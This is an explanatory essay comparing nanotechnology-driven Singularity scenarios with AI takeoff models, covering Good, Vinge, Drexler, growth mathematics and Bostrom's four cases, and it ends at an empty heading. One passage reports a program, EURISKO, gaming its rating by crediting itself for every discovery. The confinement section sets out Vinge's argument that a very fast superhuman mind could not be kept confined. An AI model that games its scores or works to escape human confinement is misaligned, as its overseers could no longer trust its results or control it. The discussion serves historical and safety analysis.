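# The nanotechnology version of the Singularity and how it compares with AI takeoff models

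## What is meant by a Singularity and by molecular nanotechnology

The technological Singularity is a postulated period in which technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that earlier expectations about human life no longer apply. Most writers point to artificial intelligence (AI) as the cause, but since the 1980s a smaller group has given a central role to molecular nanotechnology, a proposed form of manufacturing in which molecular machines would build products to atomic specification. The engineer Eric Drexler argued for it in a 1986 book. Both accounts rest on feedback, in which growth in some quantity speeds up its own further growth, but they differ over which quantity that is and therefore over what might limit its growth.

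### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The earliest known use of "singularity" in this sense is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, which concerned technology in general, and he gave no date or mechanism for the singularity.

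Von Neumann had written about acceleration in 1955, in Fortune. *Can We Survive Technology* argued that industry had been able to expand safely while it could spread over more territory and larger political units, and that this room ran out in the first half of the twentieth century. Von Neumann wrote that the lack of room limited safety, not technical progress itself. Neither this argument nor Ulam's sentence involves thinking machines. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which tied the term to superhuman minds, conceded that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress".

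In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) expected machine intelligence to develop in stages. He supposed that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one with the intelligence of the baby Newton only a little more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. Good expected "an explosive development in science" to follow, by which he meant far faster than any science had ever moved. He offered 1978 as the date, "for what it is worth". An editor cautioned in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a long time to make headway on them.

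By 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good was applying the idea of an explosion to intelligence rather than science. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that is far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition, but many later writers omit it.

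In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later laid out the reasoning step by step. He starts from a machine that humans have designed and that is more intelligent than they are. It is also better at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Since humans designed the first machine, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to that machine. The argument assumes that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between systems. Chalmers grants this for the sake of argument and notes that others may deny it. The argument also allows that disasters, a lack of will, or people acting deliberately could stop the process.

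Good's argument does not specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the successor designs one 5 per cent more intelligent again, the next gain is 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but even an endless series would never get more than about 21 per cent above the first machine. An intelligence explosion requires gains that do not shrink too quickly, and the ability to design a better machine does not by itself guarantee this.

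### Molecular nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology is manufacturing by mechanosynthesis, in which molecular machines would control where each chemical bond forms. A mechanical arm or tip would press a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece until a bond formed, then withdraw, leaving one or a few atoms behind. Many such steps would build an object in which every atom had a specified position. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, the chemist controls the temperature, ingredients and catalyst, but the molecules react wherever they happen to collide in the right way in a liquid or gas.

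Drexler's first design for such a machine was the assembler, a device small enough to work on single molecules and programmable enough to build a wide range of structures, including copies of itself. From 1992 the technical proposals turned to the nanofactory, but nobody has built either machine. In a nanofactory, the molecular machinery stays fixed inside a box and joins small parts into larger ones until it has made a finished product. One nanofactory could make the parts for another, but its machinery would not move around and copy itself outside the box.

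The nanotechnology on sale today differs from molecular nanotechnology. Sunscreens contain titanium dioxide particles a few tens of nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and some plastics contain carbon nanotubes for strength. Manufacturers make these materials in bulk, with varying sizes and many defects, and use them because matter behaves differently in very small pieces. No machine puts the atoms in place, and the materials cannot build anything, including copies of themselves. A growing market for nanomaterials is therefore not evidence that assemblers are coming.

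The ribosome, which makes the proteins in every living cell, is a programmable molecular machine. It moves along a strand of messenger RNA, a copy of a gene, three chemical letters at a time. For each triplet, a carrier molecule brings the matching amino acid, and the ribosome bonds it to the end of a growing chain. A different strand yields a different protein, so bacteria that carry the human gene for insulin make human insulin with their own ribosomes. But the range of products is narrow. The ribosome works in water and joins some twenty standard amino acids with one kind of bond, and the finished chain has to fold itself into shape. Researchers long disputed whether machines could do anything similar with stiffer materials and many kinds of bond.

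Ribosomes also make the protein for new ribosomes, which can then make more. The protein parts of one bacterial ribosome contain roughly 7,500 amino acids, and a fast ribosome adds about 20 a second, so it needs around six minutes to make the protein for another ribosome. The cell must also make the RNA parts, the membrane and everything else, and a well-fed gut bacterium takes about 20 minutes to double. Hopes for nanofactories rest on the same kind of exponential growth. If a one-kilogram nanofactory could make its own weight in new nanofactories every day, and each of those did the same, there would be about a million tonnes of them after 30 days, provided someone could supply the raw material and power.

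### Intelligence, productive capacity and the rate of invention

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* identifies nine meanings of the term in use, including accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, and a horizon past which nobody can predict the future. Sandberg notes that writers often mix meanings that are likely to occur together but do not have to. The prediction horizon concerns what people can foresee and need not involve any particular kind of growth. Discussions of the Singularity also tend to conflate several kinds of growth, which should be kept apart because growth can occur without invention, as when a colony of bacteria doubles for hours.

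Intelligence, the ability of a mind or group of minds to solve problems, is one of three quantities that matter in the nanotechnology version of the Singularity. It grows through the feedback loop I. J. Good described, in which better designers design better designers. In principle, this loop could run entirely inside existing computers, without new factories. It would stall if each improvement made the next one much harder to find.

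Productive capacity is the amount of goods that an economy, or a single factory, can make in a given time. In the nanotechnology version of the Singularity, it grows through a feedback loop in which machines make more machines. This growth doesn't require greater intelligence or better designs. Shortages of energy, raw material or space would stop it, as they stop the growth of bacteria in a dish.

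The rate of invention is the number of useful new designs and discoveries per year. It can rise because minds improve, because there are more of them, or because each discovery supplies tools for the next. In the economist Michael Kremer's model of population growth, which Sandberg reviews, a larger population contains more talented people, who improve technology faster, and better technology supports a larger population. The model includes no superhuman minds. Slow experiments and a dwindling supply of things left to discover can both slow invention.

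Von Neumann's remark and Good's 1962 essay are mainly about the rate of invention, while Good's 1965 paper is about intelligence. Self-copying assemblers by themselves would raise productive capacity. It would take a further argument to show that they would also lead to faster invention or greater intelligence.

### Exponential growth and growth to infinity in finite time

One small equation covers the main possibilities for any of these quantities:

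X′ = gX^φ

X is the size of the quantity, X′ is the speed at which it grows, and g is a positive constant. The exponent φ measures how strongly the present size feeds back into growth. Dividing both sides by X gives the proportional growth rate, X′/X = gX^(φ−1), which determines how long X takes to double. If φ is 1, this rate is always g, so the doubling time is constant and growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, the rate falls as X rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so fast that their sum is finite, so X becomes infinite at a definite date.

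Suppose X starts at 1 and g is 0.1, with time in years. For φ = ½, the solution is X = (1 + 0.05t)². For φ = 1, it is X = e^(0.1t), where e is about 2.718. For φ = 2, it is X = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which grows without bound as t approaches 10. All three initially grow at 10 per cent a year.

| X reaches | φ = ½ | φ = 1 | φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5 years |
| 4 | 20 years | 13.9 years | 7.5 years |
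| 8 | 36.6 years | 20.8 years | 8.75 years |
| 16 | 60 years | 27.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 1,000 | 612 years | 69 years | 9.99 years |
| infinity | never | never | 10 years |

An example that Chalmers takes from an early essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky belongs in the last column. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, and the third six months. If this pattern continues, the doubling times add up to four years, by which point speed has passed every finite level. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, since designers could become faster without becoming more intelligent.

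If the exponent is only slightly above 1, X still becomes infinite at a finite date, but that date is far off. With φ = 1.1 and the other numbers unchanged, it is 100 years away. After the first ten years X is 2.87, compared with 2.72 under plain exponential growth, and errors in economic or technical data could easily hide that difference. Someone who fits curves to a decade of progress may therefore be unable to tell whether the process has a finite end date.

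Two kinds of growth can also reach infinity together when neither would alone. Sandberg describes a model in which capital (machines and buildings) helps to produce new technology, and technology helps to produce more capital. If new technology depends on existing technology with an exponent of 0.6, progress slows down when capital is fixed, because the exponent is below 1. When technology is fixed, capital growth slows down too, because of diminishing returns. If both can grow, the outcome depends on the sum of the exponents for existing technology and for capital used in research. When that sum is above 1, the model reaches infinity in finite time, even with a constant population. A theory that combines self-expanding production with faster invention can therefore predict runaway growth even if neither process would run away by itself.

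No real quantity becomes infinite. In the φ = 2 example, X reaches 1,000 less than four days before it would become infinite, and the next doubling takes under two days. Ten doublings later, the doubling time is about two and a half minutes, which is less than a ribosome takes to make its own protein. Long before then, some step that takes a fixed time, such as moving material or running an experiment, would limit the growth rate. Energy and matter also run out. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of the time elapsed. Growth that depends on resources must therefore eventually fall below exponential.

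Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen analysed the equation in 2007 as a model of knowledge. They ruled out φ above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. They also ruled out φ below 1, because knowledge would then have started from nothing at a definite date in the past, which left only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a model need not hold for all time to be right about the present. Equations for gravity also contain infinities, and physicists treat them as signs of where the theory stops applying. Sandberg's view seems better, but it means that the infinity can't be used to predict how far growth will go before some other factor takes over.

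The best-known test of such a curve used human population. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted nearly 2,000 years of estimates to a formula that is almost exactly the φ = 2 case, and announced that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The calculation had an error of five and a half years either way. When the date came, the world had a little over eight billion people. According to Sandberg, the curve fitted well until about 1970, after which population grew more slowly than it predicted. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, von Foerster never believed in the infinity and expected social,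 biological or ecological limits to act first. The limit was mostly social, as people began having fewer children decades before any shortage of space.

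## 1981 to 1992: Drexler's argument that assemblers and automated design speed each other up

Eric Drexler based his argument on a mechanism rather than a fitted curve like von Foerster's. People would use the molecular machinery of living cells to build better molecular machines, then use those to build even better ones. He first published the idea in 1981, connected it to computing and AI in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* in 1992. He made the claim about runaway progress almost entirely in the 1986 book.

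### From designed proteins to assemblers

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested using machines to build smaller machines, which would build still smaller ones, down to the scale of molecules. Drexler (1981) proposed starting at the molecular scale instead, in *Molecular engineering*, a paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. If chemists learned to design proteins that folded into chosen shapes, bacteria carrying artificial genes could make those proteins as parts for molecular machines. The parts could then assemble themselves in solution, as the fifty or so molecules of a ribosome do in a test tube.

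Nobody at the time could predict how a natural protein would fold. Drexler argued that a designer has an easier task than a scientist, because the designer can choose proteins that fold predictably. Evolution keeps any protein that folds reliably, whether or not a chemist could have predicted its shape. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, drawn from twenty kinds, has about 10^1,300 possible sequences. If only one in 10^700 folded predictably, designers would still have about 10^600 to choose from. In a 1988 postscript, Drexler cited alpha-4, a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch. It was more than twice as stable as typical natural proteins of its size, although chemists still could not predict how proteins fold in general.

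Protein machines are soft, and most need water. Drexler expected them to build a second generation of machines from stiffer materials, with atoms bonded in all three dimensions. These machines would be able to work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures. He wrote that anyone who denied this was possible would have to claim that chemists will never design proteins, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build anything tougher than themselves. Critics later focused on the step from protein machines to stiff ones.

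The paper contains the beginnings of a theory of growth. People cannot build by hand at the molecular scale, so production would have to be fully automatic, and the labour cost of making both goods and more production equipment could approach zero. Drexler also estimated that a cubic centimetre could hold at least 10^15 computing elements. He did not yet connect automatic production with computing, and he did not discuss thinking machines.

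In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler called the second-generation machines assemblers. In chapter 1 he writes that they would "let us build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". He expected these developments within ten to fifty years, between 1996 and 2036. Yet in chapter 3 he argues that engineers cannot reliably predict when a technology will arrive, only what natural law will eventually allow. By that reasoning, his dates deserve much less confidence than his claim that assemblers are possible.

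### How fast a replicator could copy itself

In Chapter 4, Drexler estimates how quickly a replicator could copy itself. He imagines an assembler of about a million atoms, with a stubby arm that follows instructions from a molecular tape. A complete replicator would also need extra arms, tape readers, machinery to process chemicals, and a simple computer of about 100 million atoms. The total is less than 150 million atoms, but Drexler assumes a billion to leave a margin for error. He also assumes the machine can place a million atoms a second, since the fastest enzymes process molecules at nearly that rate and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one could swing correspondingly faster. At that rate, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.

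Ten hours contain 36 such periods. If every copy also made copies, the number would double 36 times, reaching 2^36, or about 68.7 billion, whereas the original machine working alone would make only 36 copies. If the atoms are mostly carbon, the 68.7 billion replicators would weigh less than two milligrams, but they would pass a tonne after about 18 hours and outweigh the Earth in less than two days. In the growth equation above, φ is 1 because the doubling time stays at 1,000 seconds and the machines never improve.

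Drexler adds that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before then. The calculation assumes that the right molecules are always within reach, and a replicator floating in a prepared liquid does not have to mine or refine them. Drexler notes that rabbits can reproduce with simpler machinery because their food supplies ready-made vitamins. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of replicator designs, describes a later version that builds its copy inside a sealed vacuum chamber but still depends on a special chemical bath for fuel and raw material.

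A shortage of energy would also stop the doubling early. Suppose each kilogram of replicators takes 10 megajoules to make, which is less than the energy in a kilogram of sugar. A tonne of them copying itself in 1,000 seconds would use 10 megawatts. After 34 more doublings, about nine and a half hours later, they would need as much power as all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. They would then weigh about 17 billion tonnes, or roughly three trillionths of the planet's mass.

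Drexler discusses how heat limits the speed of building large products, since nearly all the energy that does not end up in chemical bonds becomes heat. He pictures a flat sheet of assembler arms laying down atoms. Each arm covers a patch 100 atoms wide and 100 long, so at a million atoms a second it lays down 100 layers a second. At that speed, a slab one metre thick would take more than a year. Faster arms could finish it in a day, but the heat from each square metre might ruin the machinery. His solution is to make many small blocks at once, somewhere easier to cool, and have larger machines stack them. Fast copying by microscopic machines therefore does not determine how fast a factory can make a car.

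*Nanosystems* replaced the sketch with engineering calculations. Drexler explained the change in an interview with the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, whose notes are titled *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*. He said the 1986 book had surveyed what might eventually be possible, while the 1992 book applied a stricter standard of proof to fewer materials and products. Freitas and Merkle describe the later book's design as a factory in which a conveyor belt carries workpieces past a series of arms, each of which does one specialised job. The finished components can enlarge the factory or make up a second one. In the interview, Drexler said that if parts one nanometre apart move at 10 centimetres a second, a device can carry out 100 million reactions a second. He suggested that the energy needed might be five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum.

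In *Nanosystems*, Drexler estimates that such systems could assemble a one-kilogram object or double the stock of production equipment, each in less than 10,000 seconds (about two hours and 47 minutes). That is up to ten times as long as the replicator of 1986 would need. At this rate, the one-kilogram nanofactory in the earlier example would multiply into a million tonnes of nanofactories in three and a half days instead of 30. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-Replicating Manufacturing Systems*, J. Storrs Hall (1999) considered a deliberately simple machine that takes 10,000 small steps to place each piece and would need about 28 hours to copy itself.

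| Estimate | Doubling time | Machines after ten hours | Time for 36 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986 | 1,000 seconds | 68.7 billion | 10 hours |
| *Nanosystems*, 1992 | 10,000 seconds | about 12 | 4.2 days |
| Hall, simple machine | 100,000 seconds | 1, still copying | 42 days |

If copying were a hundred times slower, ten hours would become six weeks, which would still be very fast for an industry. The estimates depend far more on the assumption that one machine can make all its own parts. If people had to supply even one component by ordinary manufacturing, the number of replicators could grow only as fast as the output of that component.

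### Designing before building

Self-copying machines would make many copies of existing designs, but Drexler also expected invention to speed up. His first reason, introduced in chapter 3, is design-ahead, which means designing products before anyone can make them. Once assemblers were close, companies and governments would know roughly what assemblers could do and would have software for simulating molecules. Competition would push them to start designing early, so years of accumulated designs could become hardware almost as soon as the first assemblers worked.

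Drexler uses Leonardo da Vinci to show when such designs can be trusted. Leonardo understood geometry and levers well enough to draw workable ball bearings some three hundred years before anyone used them, and lacked only good enough parts. His aircraft could never have flown, because nobody yet had a science of aerodynamics. Drexler thought molecular machines resembled the bearings, because physicists already knew the laws that govern ordinary matter and atoms of a given kind are identical. Designers would not need exact answers either. The builder of a suspension bridge, for example, only has to show that the load on a cable stays below its breaking point, and can leave a wide margin. Drexler later called this kind of work exploratory engineering. *My Critique of Drexler*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes him describing it as a study of "the timeless implications of known physical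 law".

Design-ahead alone produces a jump rather than a runaway process. If engineers spent ten years designing molecular products at the usual pace and assemblers then built them all in a year, people outside the field would see ten years of progress in one. After that, new products would appear only as fast as engineers could design them.

The size of the backlog depends on how well designs work without tests. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that soft molecular systems, such as those made of protein, are difficult to design but fairly easy to make, while rigid ones are simple to design but nobody can make them yet. Design-ahead therefore suits the later machines better than the early ones needed to build them. However, designers would accumulate plans for the later machines without any working examples to check them against.

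### The loop between design software and assemblers

In Chapter 5, Drexler extends the one-off jump into a feedback loop. Software that designs molecules would help chemists build the first assembler sooner. It would also add designs to the backlog faster, so the jump after the first assembler would be larger. Assemblers would then build computers much smaller and faster than any made by existing methods. Design software would run even faster on those computers, and assemblers could build its designs, including those for better computers, soon after it finished them.

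This loop mainly produces runaway growth in the rate of invention. Self-copying assemblers remove the delay between designing a product and having a large supply of it, and faster computers remove the delay before the next design. Neither change requires a machine cleverer than a human engineer. Unlike Good's loop, Drexler's could begin with software that was good only at engineering.

Drexler separated technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. Automated engineering belongs to technical AI. Passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, is a goal for social AI. Drexler thought automated engineering might be easier than passing the test, because a machine can solve an engineering problem without imitating human knowledge or mistakes. However, programs could pass for people in conversation before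 any could design an airliner without human help.

Drexler's evidence that machines could design came from programs of the early 1980s. "Silicon compilers" turned a description of what a chip should do into a detailed layout with little human help, but they did not learn from one design to the next. EURISKO, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and colleagues at Stanford, could revise its own rules of thumb. One rule it generated gained the highest possible rating by listing itself as partly responsible for every valuable discovery, and Lenat had to give the program ways to remove such rules.

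EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller TCS, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under two hundred pages of rules. The program designed fleets and tested them in simulated battles all night, and in the morning Lenat threw out the poor ones and guided the next round. Their odd-looking fleet won the 1981 national tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet. Lenat credited the program with about 40 per cent of the results and himself with the rest.

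This is good evidence that a program can find designs that people overlook, but weaker evidence about engineering. The game's simulator included every rule that mattered, so a fleet that won in simulation would also win at the tournament. A simulation of molecules leaves things out, and a program that searches hard for high scores will tend to find designs that score well only because of those errors. Automated engineering could therefore speed up only as far as the simulations were accurate or physical tests were quick.

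### Copying the brain

Drexler was much less sure about programming general intelligence than about building assemblers. He thought assemblers could be designed using only known physics and chemistry, but that matching human abilities would need new insights into psychology. Since nobody can know in advance what science will discover, he considered general intelligence "beyond firm projection".

Even so, he called advanced AI inevitable, because nanotechnology offered a way around the missing insights. Molecular machines the size of viruses could study a brain cell by cell, and molecule by molecule where necessary. Engineers would learn how neurons work, build faster artificial equivalents, and connect them in the same pattern, without having to understand how that pattern produces thought. Synapses, the connections between neurons, change as a brain learns, so Drexler imagined a tiny computer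 and assemblers beside each artificial synapse to change it in the same way.

Drexler's confidence in AI thus rested largely on his confidence in assemblers. The copying argument also assumes that researchers could tell which features of a neuron matter. The designers of the photocopier knew that it had to reproduce the marks on a page but not the chemistry of the paper. Working out which features of a neuron to copy might itself take new science.

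Four decades later, nobody has built an assembler, while programmers have made AI systems that write software and prove new theorems without copying a human brain. AI has advanced much further than assemblers, although Drexler considered the case for assemblers firm and the progress of AI less predictable. This does not show that assemblers are impossible, since he claimed to know what engineers could build, not when. But the loop can no longer run in quite the order he described, in which assemblers supply the hardware for the first advanced AI.

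### A million times the speed of a brain

Drexler estimated how fast AI might think by comparing the components of brains and electronics. Experimental electronic switches were already a hundred million times faster than synapses, which respond in thousandths of a second. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, which move at less than 100 metres a second. Using the smaller ratio, he concluded that an electronic copy of a brain could run about a million times as fast as the original. He called the estimate crude because a synapse does more than a switch.

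His illustration is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, built by assemblers and full of circuits and cooling channels. It uses 15 megawatts, a million times the roughly 15 watts he allows for a brain, and three tonnes of water a minute carry the heat away. The water would warm by about 70 degrees Celsius, so cool tap water would leave close to boiling, as Drexler says. In ten seconds the block does ten million seconds of thinking, or 2,778 hours, which is nearly a year of eight-hour days with no days off. In an hour it does the work of about 360 such years. Ten seconds of operation uses 42 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which Drexler priced at about a dollar.

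The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that someone has a design for a mind to run on the block. Power use also rises with speed, because each brain's worth of thought still takes about 15 watts. Drexler adds that a building could house the equivalent of ten thousand cooperating minds, and that a large power station could run them all at ten thousand times human speed. That would take 1.5 gigawatts, the same as a hundred sapphire blocks.

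Engineering also requires experiments, which Drexler expected to slow automated design systems, but less than most people would suppose. Engineers test a new alloy because tiny cracks and details of processing affect its strength. Assemblers would build to exact specifications, so calculation could replace many of these tests. For the remaining tests, assemblers could build microscopic apparatus in minutes, and the design systems could run a million experiments at once.

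The tests that remain limit how much a project gains from faster design. If a project is 90 per cent design and 10 per cent waiting for results, making the design a million times faster without shortening the waiting makes the whole project only ten times faster. A thousandfold speedup would also require cutting the waiting by about 99 per cent. Running experiments side by side does not help when each one depends on the result of the last, and some experiments take as long as the process they study. A gut bacterium, for example, takes 20 minutes to double, which would feel like 38 years to a mind working a million times faster than a human one.

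Drexler's claim is therefore most plausible for small, stiff machines whose physics is well known. It is weaker for medicine, where researchers may have to wait for cells or patients to respond. It is also weak for the period before the first assembler, when chemists would still be working with proteins in ordinary laboratories and could not build their apparatus in minutes. Faster design software could shorten that period, but the loop could not approach full speed until an assembler existed.

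### The plateau

Drexler expected the acceleration to end, unlike the speed explosion in Yudkowsky's example. He thought technology would make "a great upward leap" once assembler-built AI took over engineering, and that many fields would quickly reach the limits of natural law, where their progress would stop. He later condensed the idea into *Drexler's Law*, published on Edge, a website of scientists and writers: "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law."

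Drexler's examples suggest how high the plateau might be. Diamond fibre could be over fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium, and a rocket engine made of such materials could weigh less than a tenth as much as a metal one. Engineers could not repeat these gains once they had perfected the arrangement of atoms, and a faster designer would only reach that limit sooner.

The plateau limits what each device can do but not the number of devices, so productive capacity could keep growing after invention had slowed, as long as machines could get more energy, matter and room. Drexler expected them to go into space for these. The rate of invention, however, would rise steeply and then fall towards zero in the fields that had reached their limits. Someone who lived through the rise might find the outcome as hard to foresee as Vinge did, even though no quantity was heading for infinity.

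### Gray goo and the advantage of arriving first

In chapter 11 Drexler describes the dangers of replicators. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s might crowd out real plants and cover the Earth with inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" that could consume almost anything might spread on the wind and destroy the biosphere within days. People in the field called this the gray goo problem. Drexler explains that the replicators need not be gray or gooey, and that the name is a reminder that something could defeat all other life and still be worthless.

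In the gray goo scenario, productive capacity grows out of control without any intelligence or invention. The replicator would have to be much more capable than the one in the bottle, since it would need to find fuel and every necessary element in soil, water and living things while copying itself. Drexler had already noted in chapter 4 that a replicator dependent on special parts would be easier to control. In chapter 11 he recommended assemblers with built-in limits, and sealed laboratories where researchers could use more general assemblers without releasing them.

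He was just as worried about deliberate use. A state with the first assemblers and designs prepared in advance could quickly build new weapons in huge numbers. Technical AI could give one side what he called "a sudden, massive lead". Assemblers would also end governments' dependence on workers, which had given even brutal rulers a reason to keep their people alive.

With exponential growth, a short head start can produce a large lead in productive capacity. A country that starts ten doublings before its rival has 1,024 times as much capacity for as long as both keep doubling. That head start would be less than three hours at 1,000 seconds per doubling, and less than twelve days at Hall's slower rate. The advantage would shrink once the leader ran short of energy or materials, or reached the plateau while its rival was still growing. To make the advantage permanent, the leader would have to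 use it before then, by seizing the resources its rival needed or by stopping the rival's programme.

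## 1993 to 1999: whether nanotechnology is enough without superhuman minds

Drexler's loop needed only software that was good at engineering and machines that could build what it designed. But the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought a Singularity required superhuman minds, and that better manufacturing could not replace them. In the 1990s a small circle of writers and researchers debated whether he was right, mostly in essays and on an email list.

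### Vinge's definition

The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes an interview in which Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote a short piece for the magazine Omni, predicting that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". This was already a problem for science-fiction writers. Vinge wrote that an author setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, or progress would make the world unintelligible.

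Vinge's 1993 essay, which began as a talk at a NASA symposium, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks and their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the brain. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Nanotechnology is not among the four routes, although Vinge knew *Engines of Creation* and praised its insight into how far technology could go. The list in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* also consists of routes to greater minds.

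Vinge supported this emphasis with a comparison from evolution. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads before trying it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected that machines running such simulations much faster still would bring a change as large as the one from animals to humans. In his account, faster invention is a result of runaway growth in intelligence.

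Von Neumann's singularity did not fit Vinge's definition, because it concerned technology in general rather than superhuman minds. Without such minds, Vinge wrote, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", citing the molecular biologist Gunther Stent.

### Stent's golden age

In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), Stent argued that progress had been accelerating for thousands of years and would soon stop. According to a 1970 review by Dickerson and Delbruck, two professors at the California Institute of Technology, Stent thought people strive to control the world because they grow up insecure. Progress makes life safer, so each generation raises children with less of this drive. He also thought science was running short of worthwhile problems. Chemistry and biology were finite subjects, while physics had no natural end but was becoming too expensive and too abstract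 to hold people's interest. Stent expected a comfortable society in which a few people kept the economy running and the rest enjoyed themselves.

If Stent was right, assemblers would hasten the end of progress by making everyone rich. Dickerson objected that farming had also freed people from a daily struggle for food, around 9000 BC, and that most of them had not become idle. The surplus supported full-time craftsmen, and later cities and writing. This is a good reply to the claim that abundance must make people less ambitious, though Dickerson also noted that farming technology changed little for thousands of years after the first burst of domestication.

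Vinge borrowed Stent's golden age but gave a different reason for it. He considered the possibility that brains are far more powerful than most researchers believed, so that the computers of 1992 fell short of them by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Machines would then become very powerful but stop improving early in the 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. People would still want progress, unlike in Stent's version, where they lose interest in it. According to Vinge, even Stent accepted that transhuman intelligence would overturn the forecast.

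### The disagreement over confinement

Vinge also disagreed with Drexler about whether people could use superhuman minds safely. Both expected such minds fairly soon and thought them dangerous. Drexler argued that people could confine them, physically or with built-in rules, and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge considered physical confinement impractical because of the difference in speed. A mind running a million times faster than its keepers would experience a year in about 32 seconds of their time. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

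The disagreement bears on whether automated engineering could remain a tool. Vinge begins his argument from speed by imagining a person locked in a house, with a human desire to get out. The argument applies to an electronic copy of a brain, such as the one in Drexler's sapphire block, but less clearly to a program that designs gears and has no model of its keepers. Drexler had separated technical AI from social AI for a similar reason. Vinge's argument about competition is harder to answer, since a company or an army might prefer a more general system even when a narrow one would do.

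Vinge called a mind that was merely fast "weakly superhuman" and doubted that speed alone would produce the deepest changes. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would reach any human insight. By this standard, Drexler's million-fold speedup would produce only weakly superhuman minds, unless those minds found a way to improve themselves.

### Bostrom's four cases

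In 1998 Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge's idea examined critically. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment and thirteen did. Vinge answered them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join a debate on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Hanson had also invited Drexler, Stent and I. J. Good, but none was among the thirteen. An anthology, *The Transhumanist Reader*, later reprinted contributions from the discussion, credited to Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013).

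The philosopher Nick Bostrom dealt most directly with nanotechnology, by which he meant a mature form with a nearly general assembler. He considered nanotechnology and superintelligence the two most important future technologies, and left open which would arrive first. His comment and its implications give four cases.

| | With superintelligence | Without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **With nanotechnology** | A Singularity, perhaps with physical changes as extreme as turning the Earth into a giant computer within days | Very fast progress by the standards of 1998, but no Singularity |
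| **Without nanotechnology** | Possibly a Singularity, without the most extreme physical changes | No Singularity |

Bostrom expected the two mixed cases to be temporary. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology should make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain. Researchers could then grow a mind with neural networks or genetic algorithms, which improve programs by repeated variation and selection. Bostrom's intuition was that this might take only a few years once the hardware was adequate. If the software proved very hard, they could upload people, copying individual brains into computers and running them faster. If uploading failed as well, the Singularity would wait until one of these problems was solved.

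But he denied that nanotechnology alone would bring a Singularity, because complex machines and medical instruments would be extremely hard to design. He guessed that it would be several years before most products were made with nanotechnology.

### Whether design would be the bottleneck

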